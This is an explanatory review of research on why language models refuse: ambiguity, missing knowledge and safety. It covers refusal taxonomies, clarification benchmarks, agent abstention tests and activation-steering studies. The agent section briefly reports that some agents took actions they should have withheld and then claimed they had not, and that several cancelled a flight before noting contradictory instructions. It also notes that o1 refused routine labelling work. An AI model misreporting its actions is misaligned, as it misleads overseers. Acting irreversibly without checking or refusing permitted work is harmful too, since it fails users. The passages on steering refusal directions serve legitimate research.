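# Why language models refuse: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful prompts

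## What counts as a refusal, and three reasons for one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to hold back in some circumstances. A refusal is any response that withholds the answer the user asked for, whatever the reason. Much of the research literature calls this abstention.

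The best-known refusals concern dangerous requests, but a model may also decline to answer harmless ones. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give short examples in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has no single answer, because films of that name came out in 1967 and 2006. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" has no answer, because the novel doesn't exist. The third is a request for a tutorial on a burglary skill. "I can't answer that" would make sense as a reply to all three prompts, but it would be a good reply only to the burglary request.

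In an ambiguity refusal, the model withholds an answer because the question is incomplete or has several readings. In a knowledge refusal, it withholds an answer because it doesn't know it, and in a safety refusal, because answering could cause harm or break a policy. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request the model should have answered. Ambiguity can lead to one as easily as danger can. For example, a model might refuse to answer until the user says which *Casino Royale* they mean, even though they have already mentioned Daniel Craig.

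### The query, the model's knowledge and human values

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) divide the reasons for refusal into three groups in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention (journal version 2025). They define abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and look for its cause in the query, the model's knowledge, or human values.

The query is the reason for a refusal when it is ambiguous or incomplete, when the accompanying material is irrelevant or insufficient, when sources conflict, or when no human or model could know the answer. Model knowledge is the reason when this particular model has too little confidence in its answer or is highly likely to get it wrong. Wen and colleagues use the human values category for threats to safety, privacy and fairness. They also include requests for the model's personal opinions, because in their view such requests treat the model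 as a person.

A question that nobody can answer counts as a defect of the query rather than a gap in knowledge, because a better model would not help. The knowledge category then contains only questions that one model cannot answer but another might, so an older model can be right to refuse a question that a newer one should answer. The placement of personal opinions is harder to defend, because a question like "What is your favorite color?" is harmless and would not be useful in a study of harmful prompts.

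The survey also gives the scheme a mathematical form. Write *x* for the user's prompt and *y* for the answer the model would give. Three functions, each with values from 0 to 1, then describe the situation:

- *a*(*x*) is the degree to which anyone could answer the prompt;
- *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in its answer;
- *h*(*x*, *y*) is the degree to which prompt and answer accord with human values. A variant, *h*(*x*), judges the prompt alone.

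A refusal function *r* combines them. A value of 1 means that the system refuses outright, 0 that it hands over the answer, and anything between that it does some of each:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 1, if any of *a*, *c* and *h* is 0

*r*(*x*, *y*) = 0, if all of *a*, *c* and *h* are 1

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*a*, *c*, *h*), otherwise

*M* stands for whatever rule the system's designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a threshold that turns every doubtful case into a yes or no. The formula describes an ideal system and doesn't imply that an actual model computes three such numbers, but it helps show how the causes differ. A system can judge answerability, and often harm, from the prompt before drafting an answer, whereas confidence applies to a particular answer. *c* also measures confidence, not knowledge. If a model is confident that some plausible-sounding person wrote *Starlight Reverie*, *c*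 will be high and the model will give a wrong answer instead of refusing.

The right reply depends on which of the three values is low. With *Casino Royale*, the model may have all the relevant information except what the user means. It can ask a clarifying question, or list the readings and give both years. With *Starlight Reverie*, a clarifying question would achieve little. The model should admit that it knows of no such novel, and if it can search the web, it might do so first. The model should decline the request about burglary. Asking for clarification or claiming ignorance would not fit, because the request is clear and the model may well have the information. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, which presents the CoCoNot dataset of requests that models should not simply carry out, describes a similar range of responses, from refusing directly to admitting inability to just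 adding a disclaimer about possible errors.

Wen and colleagues also argue that a refusal should not end the conversation. It can prompt the system to ask the user for more detail or to retrieve more data. This is good advice for ambiguous questions and gaps in knowledge. It is less useful for harmful requests, because missing information is usually not the reason for refusing them.

Some replies fall between answering and refusing. A model may say that it cannot answer and then offer a guess, which Wen and colleagues treat as partial abstention. Drawing on earlier work, they distinguish five ways a model can abstain: it may say that it cannot help, dispute the question, give several perspectives without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or say that it lacks knowledge or certainty. They class a reply that ignores the question, or replaces it with another without saying so,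 as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention.

Of these five expressions, the bare statement that the model cannot assist is the least informative because it fits every cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training, divides a typical safety refusal into a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and a rationale. Only the rationale shows that the model refused for safety, and not because the question was unclear or it didn't know the answer.

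### "Cannot" and "should not"

Models acquire most of this behavior in post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction fine-tuning), then reward it for the kinds of responses that people or other models prefer. If the examples include refusals, the model learns to refuse, and the examples influence when it refuses and how it words the refusal.

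Companies mostly keep their post-training data private. To find out what sorts of refusal public datasets contain, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, collected 8,650 pairs of requests and responses and labeled each with one or more reasons for refusal. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team started from a small set of refusals, searched for similar responses, checked the candidates with a language model, and repeated the process. This kind of search tends to find more of what it began with, and some public datasets leave refusals out on purpose. The collection therefore shows the variety of refusals in public data better than how common each sort is. The team notes that an unbiased count would need many annotators and a large random sample.

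Their taxonomy separates requests the model should not fulfill from those it cannot. It has 16 categories, with six reasons for refusing under "should not" and eight under "cannot". The other two categories, "not a refusal" and an exception for tasks such as translating a text that the user supplies, are not reasons for refusing.

The "should not" reasons are the developer's instructions, the law, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and content unsuitable for a workplace. They also apply to requests that would not hurt anybody. For example, a tutoring program whose developer has told it to give only hints will refuse to write out a student's algebra solution, and a chatbot may decline to reproduce song lyrics.

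The "cannot" reasons are more varied. Some concern what the system can do. A text-only model cannot draw a cat, and a weak one may decline to multiply two six-digit numbers. These reasons fit only loosely under the heading of model knowledge. Others concern knowledge in the ordinary sense, such as when an event took place after the model's training ended, a fact was missing from the training data, or nobody knows the answer. A further category, "missing identity", covers requests for the model's preferences.

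The taxonomy has no separate category for ambiguity. The closest is "missing context", which it groups with gaps in knowledge under missing information. Examples include "Find the nearest restaurant" from a user who has not given a location, and a request to fix a program that the user has not supplied. In the restaurant example, the model only asks for the location, so von Recum and colleagues count at least some clarifying questions as refusals. The *Casino Royale* question would presumably go here too, but unlike the other requests it looks complete, and a user who knows of only one film may not realize that anything is missing.

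The "invalid premise" category covers some other defective questions, such as "Who is the Pope of Maxvorstadt?" (Maxvorstadt is a district of Munich). The fault lies in the question, as it does with an ambiguous one, but the remedy is to correct the user. *Starlight Reverie* is harder to classify. Someone who knows that the novel does not exist will say that the question has an invalid premise. If a model has no information about the title, though, the book could be real but obscure, and the problem would then be a limit of the training data. Itai and colleagues chose to treat invented titles as beyond the model's knowledge, which seems better for a study of what happens inside the model.

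The categories in the two schemes therefore overlap but don't match one to one. The requests in the table below are examples from *Cannot or Should Not?*, except for the general description of a recent event. The middle column follows from the definitions in *Know Your Limits*.

| Request | Cause according to Wen and colleagues | Category according to von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest restaurant, with no location | Query | Cannot: missing context |
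| The color of Alexander the Great's eyes | Query | Cannot: unknown information |
| The result of an event after the model's training | Model knowledge | Cannot: knowledge cutoff |
| The model's favorite color | Human values | Cannot: missing identity |
| Tips for getting away with shoplifting | Human values | Should not: legal compliance |

The three-cause scheme is more useful for anyone interested in ambiguity, because "cannot" groups unclear questions with unknown facts, and these call for different replies. The finer categories have the advantage of separating requests for shoplifting tips from questions about favorite colors, which both fall under "human values" in the three-cause scheme.

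Four annotators labeled the reason for refusal in 501 of the cases, without seeing one another's labels or any suggestion from a model. Von Recum and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.59, below the 0.67 that the team considered sufficient. At least three of the four chose the same label in 70.2% of cases, and no two agreed on any label in 9%.

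Agreement also varied by category. Where "missing context" was the majority's choice, it made up on average 64% of the annotators' labels. For "invalid premise" the figure was 33%, the lowest of any category. So of the taxonomy's two categories for defective questions, "missing context" is fairly easy to recognize, while "invalid premise" is the hardest of all the categories.

The team chose the 501 cases for variety and favored unusual ones, so everyday refusals are probably easier to classify. In the full collection, 72.4% of cases have a single label, but this figure probably makes the categories look more distinct than they are, because the model GPT-4o had proposed labels in advance and only one annotator checked each case. Much of the difficulty came from the many responses that were one short sentence and gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess the reason from the request.

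Language models had the same difficulty when von Recum and colleagues tested several as judge models, which label another model's responses. The best, Mistral Large, chose the human majority's label in 52.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 51.1%, compared with about 6% by chance. OpenAI's o1 often refused to do the labeling. These models are from 2024, and their scores are out of date. Itai and colleagues used a newer judge, gpt-oss-120b, in 2026, but they only asked it whether a response withheld an answer, not why, so their work gives no newer figure for the harder task. A better judge would still have to label the same one-sentence replies.

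### Requests with more than one cause

Von Recum and colleagues first hoped to make the categories mutually exclusive, but gave this up while building the taxonomy. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, for example, the model should not produce it because the content breaks a policy, and cannot produce it because it has no means of making images. Either reason is enough for a refusal. Two "cannot" reasons can also overlap. A request for a video showing 10³⁰ digits of π, one per frame, requires a format the model does not have and a calculation it could not finish.

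However the reasons for refusal are divided, it is nearly always possible to write a request to which several apply. A rule of precedence, such as policy always outranking ability, could force each case into a single category, but the result would no longer match what people ordinarily mean by the reason for a refusal. The team instead let each case carry one or more labels. They wanted a taxonomy that covers every reason, even if more than one applies to a case.

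All three of the causes in *Know Your Limits* can apply to the same request. For example, a user might ask for John Smith's home address. Many people have that name, the model may not have an address for any of them, and disclosing one could breach someone's privacy. In the notation above, *a*, *c* and *h* are all low. The value of *r* will be high, but it doesn't show which of the three made it high.

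Fixing one cause of a refusal can leave another in place. If the text-only model is connected to an image generator, it can make the graphic image, but the policy still forbids it. If the user explains which John Smith they mean, his address is still private. Separating the causes also matters for research, because a study that treats every refusal as a response to harm will include some caused by ambiguity or missing knowledge.

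### Activations, directions and steering

The wording of a refusal often hides its cause, but it may be possible to find the cause inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers called an activation. Qwen3-4B, the small open model on which Itai and colleagues did most of their work, has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,560 numbers. Individual numbers mean little to a human reader, so researchers compare the activations of whole groups of prompts.

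The simplest comparison is a subtraction. Let *D*⁺ be a set of prompts that the model should refuse and *D*⁻ a set that it should answer, and let *x*(*q*) now stand for the activation that the prompt *q* produces at some chosen layer. The refusal direction *d* is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the second:

*d* = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *x*(*q*) over all *q* in *D*⁺ − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *x*(*q*) over all *q* in *D*⁻

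Here |*D*⁺| and |*D*⁻| are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for the prompts to refuse and (1, 2) for the prompts to answer. The refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Its second number is zero because both groups have the same average there. It is called a "direction" because we can picture it as an arrow from the average activation for prompts to answer to the average for prompts to refuse.

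Researchers first computed such directions for harmful prompts. Itai and colleagues apply the same subtraction to ambiguous questions and to questions about invented things, so they have one direction for each cause of refusal.

However, the subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two sets, not just the one of interest. If all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones questions, part of the arrow would reflect grammar. Matched pairs, in which two prompts differ only in the feature that should trigger a refusal, reduce this problem. The *Casino Royale* question is paired with "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?", the question about *Starlight Reverie* with one asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the burglary tutorial with a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. The first pair is more closely matched than the last because adding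 a year doesn't change the subject, while a request for a burglar's skill can't be made harmless without changing what it is about.

Given a direction for each cause, one can ask whether they resemble one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two directions and ignores their length. For directions *u* and *v* it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

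where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two arrows. A value of 1 means that the directions are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The directions (4, 0) and (3, 3), which lie 45 degrees apart, have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Intuitions from two dimensions do not carry over very well to 2,560. With that many numbers, two directions picked at random will nearly always be close to perpendicular, typically within about 0.02 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 may look feeble, but it would be far more than chance alone could explain. It might still have a dull explanation, for instance if the refusable prompts in both sets happened to be shorter than their partners.

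A difference in activations might accompany refusals without helping to cause them. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model is writing, and observing how the output changes. If adding the direction makes the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered, and subtracting it has the reverse effect, the direction has some causal influence on refusing. Steering can also test whether different kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism. If a direction computed only from ambiguous questions made a model more reluctant to name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, that would be evidence that ambiguity refusals and knowledge refusals overlap in this way. However, a very strong push can disrupt a model's writing altogether, and researchers have to rule that out before they count the result as a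 refusal.

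## How models handle ambiguous questions

Ambiguous questions differ in what the user has left open. On this basis, Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, distinguish six kinds of ambiguity:

- time: "Who was the president?" depends on the year;
- identity: "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to several unrelated characters;
- version: "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014;
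- scope: "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be asking for a continent, a front or a battlefield;
- meaning: "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could ask for a translation or for a plant with that symbolic role;
- place: "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has one answer in the United States and another in Britain.

These kinds of ambiguity overlap. "Who was the president?" leaves out both the country and the year. The *Casino Royale* question is ambiguous about version if the two films count as adaptations of one novel, but about identity if they count as separate works that share a title.

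Much of the research on ambiguity draws on the test questions in *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question, and when they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer. For example, they split a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out into one about its London premiere (4 November 2001) and one about its cinema release (16 November). Over half of the questions were ambiguous. The collection is useful for experiments because each ambiguous question comes with clear versions that differ from it by only a few words.

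Many of these ambiguities are hard to see. Annotators often found them only after reading several Wikipedia pages, and a model that gives the date of the cinema release makes a minor mistake at most. AmbigQA also applies the label "ambiguous" broadly. It includes "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" because annotators answered with a peak, a state and a country, although all three answers describe the same spot. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. By that test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. So when a model doesn't ask for clarification on an AmbigQA question, sometimes the question didn't need any.

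### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one setting they asked the model for an answer, and in another they asked it whether the question was ambiguous. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, then marked whether each reply from the first setting answered, refused or asked a clarifying question. A reply could do more than one of these. The table gives the results in percent. The figures for clear questions called ambiguous are 100 minus the accuracy that Su and Cardie report.

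| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Clarifying question asked, ambiguous | Clarifying question asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
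| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Nine of the ten models labeled most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. But when asked to answer the same questions, the models answered between 86% and 99.5% of them, asked for clarification on at most 4.9%, and refused at most 1.7%. Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity to some extent but don't mention it unless asked.

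The evidence for the gap in behavior is strong, but the evidence that the models detect ambiguity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Six of the ten models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. GPT-4.1 called about half of the rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have a single reading. The instructions may have encouraged this by listing several kinds of ambiguity and asking for the possible interpretations. A clarifying question doesn't always indicate that a model has detected ambiguity, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often about clear questions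 than about ambiguous ones.

A reply that gave both release years for *Casino Royale* would count as a direct answer, because it neither refuses nor asks anything. The figures therefore show that the models rarely ask for clarification, but not that they always choose one reading without telling the user. The judge's labels are also somewhat unreliable. It found that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked for clarification on 0.3%, which should leave about 99% as direct answers, but it put only 91.7% in that category. This seven-point gap is larger than any of the clarification rates, though it hardly threatens the conclusion that clarifying questions are rare.

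Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages that a search had retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Six models also became less likely to label an ambiguous question ambiguous, with GPT-4o's rate falling from 80.3% to 62.4%. This is surprising, because passages about two films should make it easier to see that they share a title. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable. If so, connecting a chatbot to a search engine could make it less likely to ask for clarification.

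### Newer models

The study dates from May 2026, but its newest model, GPT-4.1, came out in the spring of 2025. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested newer models in conversations with a simulated user who had one reading in mind. The model could ask up to five questions before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 1.4 questions on average and arrived at the intended reading in 84% of conversations. GPT-5 Mini asked 1.2 and succeeded in 77%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash asked 1.1 and succeeded in 73%.

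Progress alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4.1, which asked for clarification on 0.3% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, asked 1.2 questions per conversation in the newer test. Two differences between the tests could explain the increase. The newer test presented asking as an option alongside answering. Ta and colleagues had also removed questions whose wording didn't reveal the ambiguity, and kept ones like "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?", where a reader can guess that several films share the title. How often a model asks evidently depends heavily on whether the setup encourages it. Every question in the newer test was ambiguous, so the results can't show whether these models would also have asked for clarification when a question was clear.

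### A signal inside the model

A model might represent ambiguity internally even if its replies show no trace of it. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for such a signal in three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out whether these contain a given piece of information. If *h* is the activation averaged over the words of the question, the probe computes

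*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the question is ambiguous. The team trained the probes on ambiguous questions and their clear rewrites, from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, a collection of questions whose answers depend on time or place. On new questions the probes were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

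The signal was concentrated in very few positions in the activation, which Zhang and colleagues call neurons. They ranked the neurons by the size of their weights and added random noise to the top ones to see when the probe stopped working. Out of thousands of neurons in each model, one each was critical in Mistral and Gemma, and three were in Llama. Both collections of questions led to the same neurons, and probes that used only these neurons did nearly as well as the full ones.

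The team then changed the neurons' values while the models answered 500 ambiguous questions they had previously answered directly. This made Llama refuse or ask for clarification on about half the questions. The effect was smaller in Mistral (18% to 24%) and Gemma (12% to 13%). Changing the whole activation instead raised the three models' rates to between 54% and 93%. Shifting the same neurons in the opposite direction turned 17% to 56% of earlier refusals and clarifying questions into direct answers.

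These probes separate ambiguous from clear questions far better than Su and Cardie's models did when asked to classify them. The models may contain information about ambiguity that they fail to use, or the probes may detect something simpler. A clear rewrite usually adds a year, a place or some other detail, so it is longer and more specific than the original, as when "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" In Gemma, the single neuron already gave over 90% accuracy at the second layer, where one would expect superficial features more than an understanding of what the user left out. Zhang and colleagues tested their few-neuron probes on 1,000 clear trivia questions, and the probes correctly classed 89% to 99% of them as clear. But trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. A better control would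 keep the length constant. Some of the matched pairs that Itai and colleagues used to find their ambiguity direction come closer to this, because they replace the topic with one that has several meanings instead of deleting a detail.

The steering results leave a similar doubt, because the team chose which way to push the neurons by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had already declined to answer. That direction could represent ambiguity, a tendency to hold back, or both. The experiment shows that these neurons influence whether the models answer, but not that the models recognize ambiguity and then suppress it.

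### Why models answer instead of asking

The usual explanation for why models ask too few clarifying questions is that one stage of post-training rewards the replies raters prefer. Raters don't see how the conversation would have continued, so a clarifying question looks unfinished next to a complete answer, even one based on a wrong assumption. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offered this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Su and Cardie make a similar argument but don't test it.

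The most direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), which studied models that are now outdated. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, it found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained Mistral 7B on these preferences, the model became less and less likely to ask clarifying questions where human speakers did. Instruction fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training, did not have this effect.

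This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. The count included all questions, not just clarifying ones, and UltraFeedback's ratings are synthetic, so they are weak evidence of what human raters like. The study did find that models trained on human preferences also used fewer clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments combined. However, Mistral's rate of clarifying questions didn't fall after preference training. It went from 0.5% of messages to 0.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Preference training seems to have had a clearer effect on when the model asked than on how often. Another possible cause is that the model had few questions to imitate even before the preference stage, since only 11.83% of the conversations in the instruction data contained any question from the assistant.

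If rewards lead models to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification, changing the rewards should change the behavior. Zhang, Knox and Choi had a simulated user reply to each clarifying question, then judged the question by whether the model's next answer was the one that user wanted. When a question and a direct answer did equally well, they favored the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Training on these judgments improved the match between the models' answers and the users' intentions by about 5% over standard preference training. The training method in *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that doesn't address what the request leaves out. A question that covers everything missing earns 1 point. These experiments show that rewards can teach a model to ask, but the original habit of not asking could still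 have another cause.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

The stakes are higher for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version contains a single change, such as a missing detail, that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. AbstentionBench, an earlier test of unanswerable questions, checks only replies, but *AGENTABSTAIN* also checks the record of the agent's actions. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25%.

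Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they shouldn't. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it shouldn't carry out, with 79.0% against 76.5%. The tasks cover eight reasons for holding back, including contradictory instructions and broken tools. Two of the eight closely resemble ambiguous questions. When a necessary detail was missing, the models got 51% of pairs right on average. When the instruction allowed several different actions, they averaged 39%, and the best model, GLM-5, got 53%.

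These agents held back far more often than Su and Cardie's models did. The comparison is not fair, though, because the agents use newer models and Liu and colleagues designed each task around a definite reason not to proceed.

Some agents notice the problem too late. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action but claimed it hadn't. Anyone who read only its replies would count these cases as refusals. Programming agents also struggle, according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). When the specification had gaps and the agent had to decide whether to ask for help, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it showed with full information. Training one model to ask better questions raised its success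 rate, and the gains carried over between general programming and database queries.

### When a best guess is better

One could object that this research overrates clarifying questions, because people ask a chatbot for quick answers and most of the time mean the obvious thing. Ta and colleagues accept this for some questions. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" from their test because one Neymar is so much more famous than the rest that asking which one was meant would be unnatural. Even people don't often ask for clarification. In the emotional-support conversations that *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* analyzed, about 3% of the human supporters' messages asked for it.

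A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one does harm *w*, and having to reply to a question costs *c*. If the model's favored reading is right with probability *p*, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average. A question is worth 1 − *c*, provided that the user's reply settles the matter and the model can then answer correctly. Asking is therefore better when

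*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *w*)

If *c* = 0.1 and a mistake does no harm (*w* = 0), the model should guess whenever it is more than 90% sure what the question means. If a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct answer is good (*w* = 9), it should guess only when it is more than 99% sure.

The proviso about the user's reply matters because a poor question wastes time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested several methods on a task in which a model must work out what a speaker is referring to. One of the methods that asked questions was right 78.2% of the time, slightly less than a method that always guessed (79.2%), and it scored worse overall once questions were penalized. A better method asked in every ambiguous case and no clear ones, and it earned a high score. The objection is therefore sound for indiscriminate questions but weaker for good ones.

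Guessing also does badly when the obvious reading is wrong. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) contains 210 questions that fit both a little-known target and a more famous alternative. Agents could search the web and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The best model, GPT-5, got only 13.73% right, although models scored up to 71.5% when they had the missing details from the start. Allowing more rounds of questions helped little because the models barely used them, but requiring them to ask raised accuracy from 14% to 40%. The questions were designed to defeat guessing, so these figures don't indicate how often guesses fail in ordinary use. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) provides some evidence from logs of real conversations. In those logs, models were a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, and early failures to establish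 what the user meant predicted later breakdowns.

A system can also list every reading with its answer, as Min and colleagues deliberately had theirs do, so that the user gets a complete response at once. For the two *Casino Royale* films, this seems better than either guessing or asking which one the user means. It works less well when there are many readings. The ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's sample had more than four each on average, and even their best model answered all the rewrites correctly for only 21.6% of the questions, so a long list would often have contained a mistake.

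An agent can't carry out all of its options. It has to cancel one flight or the other, and a mistake may do a lot of harm. By the calculation above, it should hold back more readily when its actions would change something than when it is only writing a report. But Liu and colleagues found that models were no more cautious when a task involved changing something. On tasks they shouldn't carry out, the models correctly held back in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only called for information.

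## Why models decline questions beyond their knowledge

A user can clarify an ambiguous question by supplying the missing detail, but rewording a question doesn't help when the model lacks the answer. The remedy then depends on why the answer is missing.

Some facts are absent from the training data, or so rare there that the model never learned them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A web search might have prevented this one. Search also helps with events after the model's training ended, but the model may not search when it needs to, because the training data can still contain an answer that used to be right, such as the name of a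 country's former leader.

A search can't find the author of a made-up novel like *Starlight Reverie*. It also can't recover lost facts, like the color of Alexander the Great's eyes, and when asked about those, the model should say that nobody knows.

An unfamiliar name can be a sign that a model doesn't know the answer, as with the invented novel and often with obscure people. That sign is missing when the question is about Alexander the Great or a country with a new leader, because the names are familiar. This matters because researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found that recognizing a name strongly influences whether a model answers.

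### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, and it continued with "Pickleball". The model had no information about anyone of that name, but in ordinary text such a sentence ends with a sport, so pretraining teaches the model to guess one. When they asked the same model the question in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

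To see where the apology came from, the team broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognizable concept, such as sports or first names. They then drew up an attribution graph, a map of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced a particular word. For the first word of the apology, the graph suggests the following steps:

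1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. The same features are active when the model corrects a user's premise or states that it has too little information. Every chat has this format, so these features seem to be on by default.
2. The name activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. The word "sport" activates other features that favor naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model begins to apologize.

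The model answers "Basketball" when "Michael Jordan" replaces "Michael Batkin". Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. On this account, a model declines unless a sign of knowledge prevents it, so it doesn't need to detect missing knowledge.

This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Lindsey and colleagues found that Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt, but more weakly. They suggest that recognizing the name weakened the "can't answer" features,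 and that once the model was going to answer, it chose a paper in Karpathy's field.

The team tested this account by steering individual features:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
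| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | The model doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | The model hallucinates |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" and "known entity" | The model eventually refuses |

Four of the five results fit the account. In the fifth, the "unknown name" features did not produce a refusal about Jordan. The team also had to push the features much harder than the original prompts did to get interesting effects, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The evidence is limited to a handful of prompts and one model.

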